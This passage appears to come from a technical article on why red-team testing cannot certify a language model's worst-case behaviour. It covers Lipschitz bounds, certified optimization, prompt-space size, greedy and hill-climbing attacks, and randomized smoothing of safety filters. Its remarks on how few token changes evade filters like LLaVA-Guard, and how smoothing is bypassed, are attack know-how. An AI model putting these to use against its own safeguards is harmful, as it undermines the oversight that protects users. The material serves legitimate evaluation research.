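*Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a similar impossibility for players who receive some information before each choice. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* extends the result to single-index models and shows that adaptation becomes possible if the reward functions are self-similar, meaning roughly that a function's behaviour at coarse scales reveals how rough it is at fine ones. A flat function with one narrow cone is not self-similar, so the player has again replaced an unknown constant with an assumption that excludes the troublesome case.

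These impossibility results do not carry over directly to red teaming, because they concern cumulative regret, which penalizes every poor choice. A red team loses only a query when an input turns out to be harmless, and its goal is to find the best input it can. Hadiji points out that a search with this goal can adapt to unknown smoothness and lose only logarithmic factors. When scores are exact, an ordinary grid already adapts. The team can build it without knowing L, and with k points per axis, its best score is within L/(2k) of the maximum for any L.

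But the team doesn't know how large L/(2k) is, so it can't say how far the true worst case may be above the best score found. Bachoc and colleagues study algorithms that must report such an error bound, so they assume that L is known. They take their lower bound to suggest that no algorithm of this kind could adapt to unknown smoothness.

### Lipschitz constants of transformers

A certificate therefore requires an upper bound on L that comes from something other than the observed scores. For a language model, the obvious source is the network itself. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes its output from these lists. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around a component called attention. If the output changed only slowly as the embeddings changed, a bound on L might follow from the model's design.

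Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the embeddings can be arbitrarily large. Each position in the text receives a weighted average of information from other positions, and the network computes the weights from products of pairs of embeddings. A small change in one embedding changes such a product in proportion to the size of the other embedding, which has no limit. The softmax function, which turns these products into weights, does have a finite constant. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that this constant is 1/2 in all the standard p-norms, and measures values of up to 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2 and 0.4995 on those from Qwen3.

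In a transformer, normalization layers keep the embeddings that reach attention within a fixed size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant of one attention layer is then at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the layer's weights and the size limit. They also measured local constants, which describe how fast the output can change near a given input, in the older language models BERT and GPT-2. These constants grew roughly as the fourth root of n on ordinary text, but as the square root on inputs constructed to be difficult. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the fourth root by about 3 and the square root by 10, so a tester who measured only ordinary text would have underestimated how fast the constants can grow.

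*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter local Lipschitz bound for attention and a training method that lowers this bound. The bound depends on how the attention weights are spread over the tokens. It can help certify the neighbourhood of one prompt, but a team would need such bounds throughout X to cover all of it.

The simplest bound for a whole model multiplies the constants of its layers. Brau and colleagues call this bound overly pessimistic in most cases, because the layers rarely all amplify the same change as much as they could. But there is no practical way to compute the exact value for a large model. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), which analyses how language models cope with artificial languages that humans could not learn, calls the exact computation prohibitive and uses a bound built from the layers instead.

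In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) instead built the limit into training. They modified attention, removed the normalization layers and capped the size of the weight matrices after every training step. A small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy on Shakespeare text. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a constant of at most 10 predicted 21.2 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an unconstrained model. With a bound of 10^110, accuracy reached 36.5 percent, and matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10^264.

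A bound of 10^264 is useless as a certificate. If the model scores 0 on one input, the bound guarantees a score below 1 on another input only if the two are less than 10^(−264) apart. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^(−45), so no two distinct 32-bit inputs are that close. Each query therefore certifies only the input tested, and it would do that without any smoothness assumption.

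That model's true constant may be far smaller than the bound. Newhouse and colleagues say their bounds may be loose, and they found that the largest internal value over a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. This is good reason to think the model behaves more smoothly on ordinary text than the bound implies, but the evidence comes from sampled inputs, so it has the same weakness as an estimated slope.

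The constants above also describe the network's direct outputs, from which it calculates next-token probabilities, whereas a red team scores a whole reply. If the model always picks the most probable token, an arbitrarily small change in the embeddings can switch the first word from a refusal to an agreement, and the score can jump. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier likewise cannot itself be Lipschitz unless its answer never changes. Random sampling removes the jump, because the probabilities change gradually and f is an average over possible replies. Small changes can still add up over a long reply. If a change to the prompt shifts each next-token distribution by at most δ in total variation, whatever the reply so far, the expected score of a reply of m tokens can change by as much as mδ. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the constant of f may therefore be up to 1,000 times the constant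 for a single token.

Known Lipschitz constants produce useful certificates for image classifiers, which score each possible label and pick the highest. If the scores taken together have constant L in ordinary Euclidean distance, the label cannot change unless the image changes by at least the gap between the top two scores divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.7, the label is safe within a distance of about 0.5. In a small image classifier, Newhouse and colleagues lowered the Lipschitz bound from 7,618.8 to 15.2 while keeping accuracy at about 45 percent. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. These certificates are also narrower than a worst-case claim, because each covers only one image and its surroundings and guarantees that the label stays the same, even if it is wrong.

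Even a much smaller constant would not make the search feasible for a language model unless the set of inputs also had a low dimension. The Shakespeare transformer represents each token with 256 numbers, so an adversary who controls a single token's embedding has a 256-dimensional space to search. If that space is a cube and the score has L = 2, a tolerance of 0.1 takes 10^256 queries.

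## Finding a bad input is easier than certifying that none is worse

A red team can find a model's worst input and have no way of knowing it. After n queries, the highest-scoring input found so far is x*ₙ. Someone who knew the maximum of the score function f could tell whether x*ₙ is good enough, but the searcher has only the observed scores. Finding the input and proving that it is nearly the worst can therefore take very different numbers of queries. Bachoc and colleagues define a count for each, given an algorithm A, a score function f and a tolerance ε.

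- The finding count, ζ(A, f, ε), is the smallest n for which f(x*ₙ) ≥ max f − ε.
- The certifying count, σ(A, f, ε), is the smallest n for which ξₙ ≤ ε, where ξₙ is the certificate that the algorithm reports after n queries.

A certificate must be valid for every function the searcher considers possible. If the searcher assumes a Lipschitz constant L, then max f − f(x*ₙ) ≤ ξₙ must hold for every f with that constant and for every number of queries n. So ζ is never larger than σ.

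The gap between finding and certifying is widest for a model that scores 0 on everything. The first query already attains the maximum, so ζ = 1. Certifying that no input scores above ε takes the full worst-case grid of about (L/2ε)^d queries, because a higher bump could be anywhere in the input space.

Other fields have the same problem. In an example from Bachoc and colleagues, a computer model in nuclear engineering gives a higher output when the hazard is greater, and a safety authority may want a proved bound on the highest possible output as well as the highest output found.

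### Querying the peak of an upper envelope

In 1972, S. A. Piyavskii and Bruno Shubert each published a method that finds and certifies at the same time. It uses the same upper bounds as LIPO. Taken over all inputs, these bounds form an upper envelope that f cannot cross. LIPO checks random candidates against the envelope, while the Piyavskii–Shubert method goes straight to its highest point:

1. Query any input.
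2. Compute the envelope and find its peak.
3. If the peak is at most ε above the best score so far, stop and report the difference as the certificate.
4. Otherwise query the input under the peak and return to step 2.

A query under the peak is useful either way, since a high score improves the best input found and a low one pulls the envelope down. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) proves that after the algorithm queries an input scoring Δ below the maximum, it never queries another within a distance Δ/L of that input.

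In a simple example, inputs lie on the line from 0 to 1, and the score rises with slope 1 from 0 at both ends to 0.5 in the middle. The searcher assumes L = 2 and wants ε = 0.01. The method queries 0, then 1, then 0.5, where it finds the maximum. The envelope still peaks at 0.75, so the certificate is 0.25. Two more queries reduce the certificate to 0.063, four more to 0.016 and another four to 0.004, which is below ε. The search therefore stops after 13 queries, and the last ten did not improve on the input found by the third.

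Just locating the envelope's peak is hard in high dimensions. Bouttier and colleagues relate this task to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space according to which of several points is nearest. The computation this diagram requires grows exponentially with the dimension, and query counts don't include it.

### The certified DOO algorithm

A method that needs less computation divides the input space into cells and keeps one upper bound per cell. Munos presents it as DOO (deterministic optimistic optimization) in *Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness*. Bachoc and colleagues add certificates. On the cube [0,1]^d with the maximum norm, their certified version works as follows.

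1. Query the centre of the cube, which is the first cell.
2. Give each cell an upper bound: the score at its centre plus L times its side length.
3. Select the cell with the highest upper bound and split it into 2^d cells with sides half as long.
4. Query the centres of the new cells one by one. After each query, report the best input so far and, as its certificate, the selected cell's upper bound minus the best score.
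5. Discard the selected cell, keep its children, and return to step 2.

The certificate is valid because the current cells always cover the whole cube. One of them contains the worst input, so that cell's upper bound is at least max f, and the selected cell's bound is at least as high.

Excluding the queries, computing time grows only as n log n. But the number of queries per split rises steeply with dimension, from 256 in eight dimensions to 1,048,576 in 20, which is more than the running budget of one million.

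### What a certificate costs

Bachoc and colleagues proved that one integral nearly determines the certifying count of the best possible algorithm:

I(f, ε) = ∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d, taken over the input space X.

The integrand measures how densely the search must sample around x. If x scores far below the maximum, one query there excludes a wide ball of neighbours. The ball's radius is about (max f − f(x) + ε)/L, so its volume is proportional to the d-th power of that radius. The number of queries needed per unit of volume is proportional to the inverse of the ball's volume, and integrating this over X gives the integral.

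The theorem states that

c · I(f, ε) ≤ σ for the best certified algorithm ≤ σ for certified DOO ≤ C · I(f, ε),

with c = c′ (1 − Lip(f)/L)^d / (1 + log(ε₀/ε)).

Lip(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f, and ε₀ is L times the largest distance between two inputs. The constants c′ and C do not depend on f or ε. The theorem requires exact scores, a known L larger than Lip(f), and an input space without isolated points or infinitely sharp corners. Pierre Hansen and colleagues had proved the upper bound for one dimension in 1991, but the general case remained open for three decades.

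The factor (1 − Lip(f)/L)^d comes from the proof of the lower bound. If a search has made too few queries, some near-worst region contains none of them, and the proof adds a bump to f there or subtracts one. The altered function's slope must still be at most L, and f may already have a slope of Lip(f), so the bump's slope can be at most L − Lip(f). A flat function therefore allows the steepest hidden bump. When L equals Lip(f) exactly, there may be no room for a bump. In two or more dimensions, Bachoc and colleagues give an example of a function that rises at the full slope L from the centre of a ball to its edge, which Piyavskii–Shubert certifies exactly in two queries.

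At the other extreme, a cautious searcher assumes an L far above the true Lipschitz constant, Lip(f). De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz (2023), in *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-Order Optimization*, note that the lower bound in this case grows at least as fast as (L/Lip(f))^d when ε is small and the worst input is away from the boundary.

The lower bound holds even for an algorithm that knows f in advance. Such an algorithm finds the worst input with its first query, but its certificate must still be valid for every function that fits the observed scores and L. A tester who is told the worst prompt therefore doesn't have to search for it, but this reduces the number of queries needed to prove that no prompt is worse by at most a constant and logarithmic factor.

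### Three functions on a line

In one dimension with ε = 0.01, a flat function has the integral 1/0.01 = 100. For the tent, the gap to the maximum at x is |x − 0.5|, and the integral is

2 ∫₀^0.5 du / (u + 0.01) = 2 ln 51 ≈ 7.9.

A third function shows what happens when a developer removes the worst failures. It is the tent with its top cut off at a height of 0.2, so inputs from 0.2 to 0.8 all score 0.2. The plateau contributes 60 to the integral, and the two slopes together add about 6. The table compares the integrals with the numbers of queries the two algorithms need when L = 2. Piyavskii–Shubert starts at the left end, and DOO starts in the middle.

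| Score function | Integral | Piyavskii–Shubert finds | Piyavskii–Shubert certifies | Certified DOO certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100 | 1 | 129 | 512 |
| Tent with peak 0.5 | 7.9 | 3 | 13 | 48 |
| Tent cut off at 0.2 | 66 | 3 | 105 | 344 |

The integral predicts the ratios between the rows fairly well for both algorithms. It does not predict the absolute numbers, and the constants make this much worse in higher dimensions. In eight dimensions with L = 1, the proof's C is above 10¹⁴. For a flat function and a tolerance of 0.1, certified DOO makes about 4.3 billion queries, compared with 390,625 for a well-placed grid. The theorem is a good guide to which functions take many queries to certify and how that number grows as ε shrinks, but not to how many queries to budget for.

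### Safe models cost the most to certify

Bachoc and colleagues do not discuss language models, so what follows is an inference from their theorem, and it depends on having a distance between inputs and a trustworthy L. The integrand is never larger than 1/ε^d, and it equals that value everywhere only if f is constant. A uniformly safe model scores 0 on every input, so for a given input space, L and ε, it has the largest possible integral and takes the most queries to certify.

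Safety training can therefore increase the number of queries a certificate requires. When the developer cut the tent off at 0.2, the model became safer, but the number of queries that Piyavskii–Shubert needs rose from 13 to 105. Low scores on most inputs allow certification with few queries only if some other input scores much higher, because the search can then ignore inputs that could not score as high.

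A uniformly bad model also has a flat score, but a red team can use the fact that no score exceeds 1, which the theorem leaves out. With a tolerance of 0.1, a single query that scores 0.9 or more ends the search. So flat functions need many queries only when their scores are low.

Noise makes the difference larger. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz let the searcher choose how accurately to evaluate each input, with greater accuracy requiring more resources. Their certified algorithm evaluates inputs coarsely where scores are far below the maximum and precisely where they are close to it. For a language model, accuracy comes from repeated samples, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. An input that scores 0.4 below the maximum then needs about a sixteenth as many samples as one that scores 0.1 below. A flat model has no inputs that score far below the maximum,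 so every input needs precise evaluation. A red team that took 185 samples at each of the 390,625 grid points in eight dimensions would run the model about 72 million times, and it would need still more runs to make all the estimates reliable at once.

### Why weak models break quickly

The finding count depends on a different feature of f, namely how much of the input space looks almost as bad as the worst case without being within ε of it. The *near-optimality dimension*, d*, measures this. Let N(ε) be the largest number of non-overlapping balls, with radius proportional to ε, whose centres all score within ε of the maximum. Then d* is the smallest exponent for which N(ε) stays below C/ε^(d*) for some constant C and every ε.

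The value of d* depends on the shape of the score near its peak. Around a cone-shaped peak, the radius of the near-worst region shrinks in proportion to ε, so the number of balls stays bounded and d* = 0. Around a rounded peak, where the score falls with the square of the distance, the radius shrinks only as √ε, and d* = d/2. For a flat function, d* = d.

*Optimistic optimization of a Brownian* (2019) restates Munos's result that DOO comes within ε of the maximum after a number of queries proportional to C log(1/ε) if d* = 0, and to C/ε^(d*) otherwise. In eight dimensions, making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by 10,000 for a rounded peak but only adds a fixed number of queries for a cone.

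This may explain why automated attackers succeed so quickly against weak models. If partial failures surround the complete ones, an attacker can follow rising scores, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, towards a complete failure and abandon most of the input space early. A model that refuses everything outside a small failing region gives no such guidance. The wide spread of success rates in Gray Swan's competition is compatible with this account, but success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish partial failures that guide the search from a large number of scattered failures.

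A low near-optimality dimension also doesn't guarantee an easy search, because C can be very large. Bouttier and colleagues give the example of a function that is 0 except on a cone with slope 1 and a small height ρ. Its near-optimality dimension d* is 0, but C is of the order of (1/ρ)^d, which is about 244 million for ρ = 0.2 and d = 12.

d* can also overstate how many queries it takes to find a bad input. A flat function has the highest possible d*, although one query finds its maximum. A model that fails completely on half its inputs also has d* = d, although random querying finds a failure in two queries on average. Bouttier and colleagues avoid this by counting only the inputs that score more than ε below the maximum, grouped into layers by how far below they are. Their bound for certifying adds a term for the remaining, near-worst inputs. On a flat function, that term accounts for all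 the queries in the bound.

Like a plain grid, Munos's second algorithm, SOO (simultaneous optimistic optimization), needs no known L. It works through the cells from large to small and splits the best cell of each size if its centre scores at least as high as the centres of the larger cells it has just split. Munos proves that SOO performs almost as well as DOO with the best choice of smoothness. However, it never computes an upper bound, so it provides no certificate.

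### When a threshold is enough

An evaluator could object that a worst-case claim requires only showing that max f ≤ τ for some threshold τ, not finding the maximum to within 0.01. Showing the bound should be easier for a model that stays far below τ.

Certifying only that f never exceeds a threshold τ is easier, because the search can stop as soon as the envelope's peak falls to τ. For the tent with a peak of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75, this takes three queries instead of 13. In effect, the evaluator certifies with a tolerance equal to the safety margin m = τ − max f, so m replaces ε in the integral.

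For a model that scores 0 everywhere, m equals τ, so the grid needs L/(2τ) queries per axis, rounded up. The table assumes L = 2.

| Threshold τ | Queries per axis | Queries in 8 dimensions | Dimensions a million queries cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100,000,000 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 390,625 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 65,536 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 256 | 19 |

Raising the threshold τ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the number of queries needed in eight dimensions from 100 million to 256. This changes only the base of the power, and the exponent is still d. Raising τ further, from 0.5 to 0.99, doesn't reduce the number, because each of the cube's 2^d corners still needs its own query as long as L is above 2τ. Once L is no more than 2τ, a single query at the centre is enough in any number of dimensions. But then nearly all the evidence for safety comes from the assumption about L, which already implies that a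 model scoring 0 at the centre cannot reach the threshold anywhere.

The evaluator also doesn't know the margin beforehand. A model whose worst case is 0.49 passes a threshold of 0.5, but proving this requires searching with a tolerance of 0.01 wherever scores come close to 0.49.

A developer may want to map the whole failing region, for example to filter it out. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, study how to locate all inputs whose score equals a given level, and their method works equally well for all inputs at or above that level. The method repeatedly halves the sides of the cells, queries their centres and discards every cell whose score is too far from the level to matter. For Lipschitz functions, the number of queries still grows as 1/ε^d in the worst case, the same rate as a plain grid, though discarding cells early can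 make the actual number much smaller.

Mapping the boundary between passing and failing is harder than finding a worst input, even on easy functions. A function with d-dimensional inputs often has only a few worst inputs, but the boundary is usually a surface of dimension d − 1. In eight dimensions, the search has to cover a seven-dimensional surface, even if the boundary is well-behaved.

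## Prompts as discrete inputs

So far, an input has been a point in a cube, and an adversary could move that point by any small amount. A prompt is a string of tokens, so the smallest change is to replace, add or remove a whole token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. A million queries can test at most one in 10^94 of them.

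The red team cannot even test every prompt that differs from a given one by a single token. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of 99,999 other tokens, so there are 1,999,980 such prompts, twice the budget of the running example. Another 1.9 trillion prompts differ by two tokens.

Most of these strings are gibberish. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^20 sensible prompts would remain, still a hundred trillion times the budget. But an adversary can send gibberish, so a worst-case claim has to cover it too, unless a filter removes it before it reaches the model.

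### Distances between prompts

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that the usual Lipschitz constant does not apply directly to text, because a text is not a list of real numbers. To assume smoothness, a red team first has to choose a distance between prompts. If the chosen distance puts prompts with very different scores close together, the constant L has to be large. If it puts prompts with the same meaning far apart, a query on one gives no useful bound on the other.

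*Hamming distance* counts the positions at which two prompts of equal length differ. "Always encrypt the file before sending it" and "Never encrypt the file before sending it" are at distance 1 (counting words for simplicity), although they ask for opposite things. Shifting words by one position can also make the distance large. "Summarise this report for my manager today" and "Please summarise this report for my manager" differ at all seven positions.

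*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The two summary requests are at distance 2. Edit distance can compare texts of different lengths, but it measures wording rather than meaning. "Cancel every order placed yesterday" and "Void all purchases from the previous day" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, so they are seven edits apart, the maximum for texts of their lengths.

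*Embedding distance* compares the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for two texts. It is usually small for paraphrases, but it can also be small for texts that differ in an important detail. For example, if a shop's assistant is allowed to refund up to $50, an embedding model may place "Refund this customer $40" and "Refund this customer $400" almost together, although obeying the second is a failure.

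Even a faithful paraphrase can completely change a model's response. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) reworded one sentence in a review of a dog groomer. Among other small changes, "some of the big name conglomerates out there" became "some of the big names below". The classifier's output went from 100 percent positive to 100 percent negative.

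*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses such cases as a mismatch between an embedding model, which measures how close two texts are, and the target model, which responds to them. If a change of wording barely moves the embedding but moves the target model's internal representation a long way, the Lipschitz constant is very large. If the embedding does not move at all while the representation does, no finite constant exists. A team could use the target model's own embeddings instead, but it would then face the huge constants and high dimensions described in the section on smoothness.

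### Covering all prompts

Suppose the team uses Hamming distance and assumes that one substitution changes the score by at most 0.05. For a tolerance of 0.1, each query then covers a ball of radius 2, which holds about 2 × 10^12 prompts. Covering 10^100 prompts therefore takes at least 5 × 10^87 queries. With fewer, some prompt is at least three substitutions from every query, so the search can miss a prompt that scores 0.15 even though every query scored 0.

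This bound is close to the true number. If the team fixes the last two tokens and tries every combination of the other 18, it makes 10^90 queries, and every prompt is within two substitutions of one of them.

The assumed limit of 0.05 is also the lowest, and therefore the most favourable, possible for a model that has both a completely safe and a completely unsafe prompt. Two prompts of 20 tokens differ in at most 20 positions, so if one scores 0 and the other 1, at least one substitution on the way between them must change the score by 0.05 or more. The table shows the effect of higher limits.

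| Largest change per substitution | Radius covered at tolerance 0.1 | Prompts per ball | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^87 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^93 |
| More than 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 10^100 |

In the last row, smoothness does not reduce the number of queries needed, and real systems may well belong there. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for text combined with images, and reports that changing one or two tokens of an unsafe prompt is often enough to switch the filter's decision.

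Even in the first row, a million queries improve the guarantee very little over a single query. If the team queries each of the 100,000 prompts that repeat a single token 20 times, every possible prompt is within 19 substitutions of one it has queried. Reducing that distance to 18 substitutions takes at least 50 million queries. A million queries can therefore guarantee a tolerance of 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 at best, compared with 1 for a single query.

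In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) prove Lipschitz constants for convolutional text classifiers that read character by character, by multiplying bounds for the separate layers. As with image classifiers, the gap between class scores then determines the size of change that cannot alter the label, measured here in character edits.

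They also trained classifiers to keep the constant at 1. On news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was both correct and provably stable for 38.8 percent of articles under one edit and 13.9 percent under two. The constant holds for all texts, so it could in principle support a covering argument, but balls with a radius of one or two characters would cover almost nothing.

### Hill climbing

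Many automated attacks avoid the problem of covering by searching locally. A simple version starts from one prompt, queries the model with its neighbours, moves to the highest-scoring one and repeats. It stops when it reaches a *local maximum*, a prompt that scores at least as high as all its neighbours.

For a model that is safe on most inputs, this guarantee is almost useless. Any prompt that scores 0 and has only neighbours that score 0 is a local maximum, so the search can stop at its starting prompt. Even confirming that a 20-token prompt is a local maximum takes two million queries.

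Query bounds for local search show that, in the worst case, hill climbing is slow even if the score has only one peak. The classic setting is the hypercube, in which an input is a set of n yes-or-no choices and two inputs are neighbours if they differ in one choice. For example, a prompt template with 100 optional phrases has 2^100, or about 10^30, versions.

Aaronson's *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments* reviews and improves lower bounds on the number of queries needed to find any local optimum, using any strategy. Llewellyn, Tovey and Trick proved that a deterministic search needs on the order of 2^n/√n queries, where n is the number of optional phrases in the prompt. For randomized searches, David Aldous proved a lower bound of about 2^(n/2) in 1983, and Aaronson sharpened it to the order of 2^(n/2)/n². With 100 optional phrases, Aaronson's bound is about 10^11 queries,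 ignoring constant factors.

Aldous's construction, restated for a search for high scores, works as follows.

1. Pick a secret input at random and start a random walk there, changing one choice at each step.
2. Give each input a score that is lower the later the walk first reaches it.
3. The secret input is now the only local maximum, because the walk reached every other input from a neighbour with a higher score.
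4. The walk forgets its starting point after about n log n steps. A searcher who has seen only inputs that the walk reached much later therefore has almost no information about where the peak is.

A randomized search can nearly match the lower bound. If there are N inputs with δ neighbours each, it queries about √(Nδ) random inputs, then repeatedly moves from the best one to a better neighbour. For 20-token prompts, that is about 10^53 queries.

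Aaronson asks why such exponentially long climbs almost never occur in practice, and does not know a good answer. For red teaming, part of the answer is that scores are coarse. If a judge gives whole numbers from 0 to 100, as in *Value Probes*, a climb can have at most 100 upward steps. From any 20-token prompt, it reaches a local maximum within about 200 million queries. But coarse scores also create large plateaus on which every prompt counts as a local maximum, so the search may stop sooner and at a lower score.

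### Greedy search and diminishing returns

Lei and colleagues looked for conditions under which a simple search is guaranteed to come close to the global maximum. In their setting, an attacker starts from a given text, has a short list of replacements for each word or sentence, and may change at most m positions. For a set S of positions, let F(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only positions in S. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

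The problem becomes easier if F is *submodular*, which means that returns diminish. Changing an additional position must then raise the score by no more when the attacker has already changed other positions than when it has not. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any position i outside B,

F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B).

A greedy search adds one position at a time, choosing the one that raises F most. If F is submodular, the search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the maximum. At any stage, adding all m positions of the best set would close the whole gap to the maximum. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those positions alone sum to at least the gap, so the best single position closes at least 1/m of it. After m steps, the fraction of the original gap that remains is at most (1 − 1/m)^m, which is less than 1/e.

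Suppose a text has 20 words with ten possible replacements each, and the attacker may change up to four words. The attacker can produce 49.6 million texts, but the greedy search needs only about 250,000 queries. That number rises quickly with each additional word, because finding F(S) requires testing the combinations of replacements for the words in S. A fifth word would need another 2.3 million queries.

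Submodularity also lets us use the greedy search's result to calculate an upper bound on the maximum score. If the search reaches 0.2, no permitted combination of changes scores above 0.2/0.63, or about 0.32, and if it reaches 0, the maximum is 0.

The last conclusion shows that submodularity is a strong assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two particular words appear together. Either word alone leaves the score at 0 and both together raise it to 1, so returns increase and F is not submodular. Neither word looks useful by itself, so the greedy search may never try the pair. Red teams worry about trigger phrases and other combined effects like this.

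Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of classifier, a simplified convolutional network and a recurrent network with one-dimensional hidden units. Neither is much like a transformer, so the 63 percent guarantee needs a separate proof for modern language models. Greedy search may still be a good way to find failures in these models.

### Exhausting a menu

A red team can also restrict the search to a finite set of prompts. For example, 1,000 harmful requests, each in 200 framings and five languages, make one million prompts. If scores are exact, querying the model with every prompt identifies the worst case in the set.

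The guarantee covers only the prompts on the menu. If the team allows two framings at once, it adds 99.5 million untested prompts. The guarantee supports a worst-case claim about the whole system only if users cannot send anything outside the menu, as with the kiosk that accepts 10,000 fixed requests.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out the same asymmetry in searches through paraphrases. A successful search proves the model is vulnerable, but a failed one is evidence only about the paraphrases tried.

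One study measured how the number of paraphrases tried affects the search for failures in FinBERT, a model that classifies the sentiment of financial text. For each of 185 sentences, a generator produced up to 40 paraphrases that a separate embedding model judged close to the original. The search changed FinBERT's answer on about 11 percent of sentences with four paraphrases each, 31 percent with 25, and 39 percent with all of them. A tester who stopped at four would have missed failures on more than a quarter of the sentences.

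A simplified linear model of FinBERT predicted that 97 percent of the sentences were vulnerable. That figure is too high because the linear model overstates how easily real paraphrases change the answer. The measured 39 percent is a lower bound on the true share of vulnerable sentences.

The paper also gives a condition under which a failed search does count as evidence. Let η be the largest permitted distance from the original text, and assume it is small enough for the linear model to be accurate. If every point up to 0.9η away has a candidate within 0.1η, the search achieves at least 80 percent of the largest possible movement towards a different answer. So if the search fails, no change of up to 0.8η will alter the original answer.

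This is another covering argument, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the wording can vary. The paper's experiments with continuous token changes used at least 32 directions. With 32, the condition requires at least 9^32 (about 3 × 10^30) candidates, but the generator supplied at most 40.

### Randomized smoothing

A developer can also change the system so that part of it becomes smooth. *Randomized smoothing* does this for classifiers, including filters that label prompts as safe or unsafe. The version in Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, builds on earlier work that deletes words at random:

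1. Delete each word of the text with a set probability, such as 90 percent.
2. Have the original classifier label the words that remain.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common label.

To see why this helps, suppose an adversary changes one word. With probability 0.9, the deletion removes that word, and the classifier receives the same words as it would have without the change. The probability of any label can therefore shift by at most 0.1. If the adversary changes r words, the deletion removes all of them with probability 0.9^r, so the shift is at most 1 − 0.9^r.

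Suppose the classifier labels every version of a prompt with words deleted as unsafe. After six words of the prompt are changed, at least 0.9^6, or 53 percent, of the versions still get that label, so it keeps its majority. After seven, the guarantee falls to 48 percent, which is less than a majority, so the *certified radius* is six words. The same argument covers insertions and deletions, so the radius holds for edit distance.

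Smoothing requires no assumption about the original classifier. At a deletion rate of 95 percent, one substitution changes the smoothed probability by at most 0.05, exactly the limit in the covering calculation above. But a 20-word prompt then keeps only one word on average, which is rarely enough to judge a request. A 228-word email keeps about 11, which may well be enough to identify it as spam.

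*AdaptDel* therefore deletes a larger share of long texts than of short ones. The table shows results for its strongest version, which tunes the deletion rate to the length of the text. The radius counts as 0 when the label is wrong.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Mean certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp review ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 56.2% | 0.8 |
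| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.1% | 2.8 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 12.4 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 10.7 |

The method works best where evidence for the label is spread throughout a long text. A jailbreak attempt can depend on a few words, and certificates for safety filters are smaller. Delattre and colleagues smoothed LLaVA-Guard by randomly replacing tokens, and certified how much an adversary could change the text of an unsafe input without getting it past the filter. The average certified change was 3.26 tokens if the adversary could only append text, and 1.02 tokens if it could change any part of the prompt.

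Even these averages are favourable, because they come from 100 examples for which at least one tested method had produced a certificate. The filter also uses a low threshold, flagging an input if the probability of an "unsafe" label is above about one in 22,000. This makes certificates larger but can cause false alarms on harmless inputs.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) analyses a filter that keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens. The certified radius is 0 if the filter keeps every token, because an adversary's change is never removed. Keeping fewer tokens can increase the radius but gives the filter less text to judge. The certificate applies only to the smoothed system, so an adversary who can reach the original model without the smoothing step can bypass it.

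*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to compute tighter certificates for any random corruption of this kind. The calculation finds the original model that does worst on an edited prompt among all those that fit the measured probability at the given prompt. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The certificate still covers only one prompt and everything within a given distance of it.

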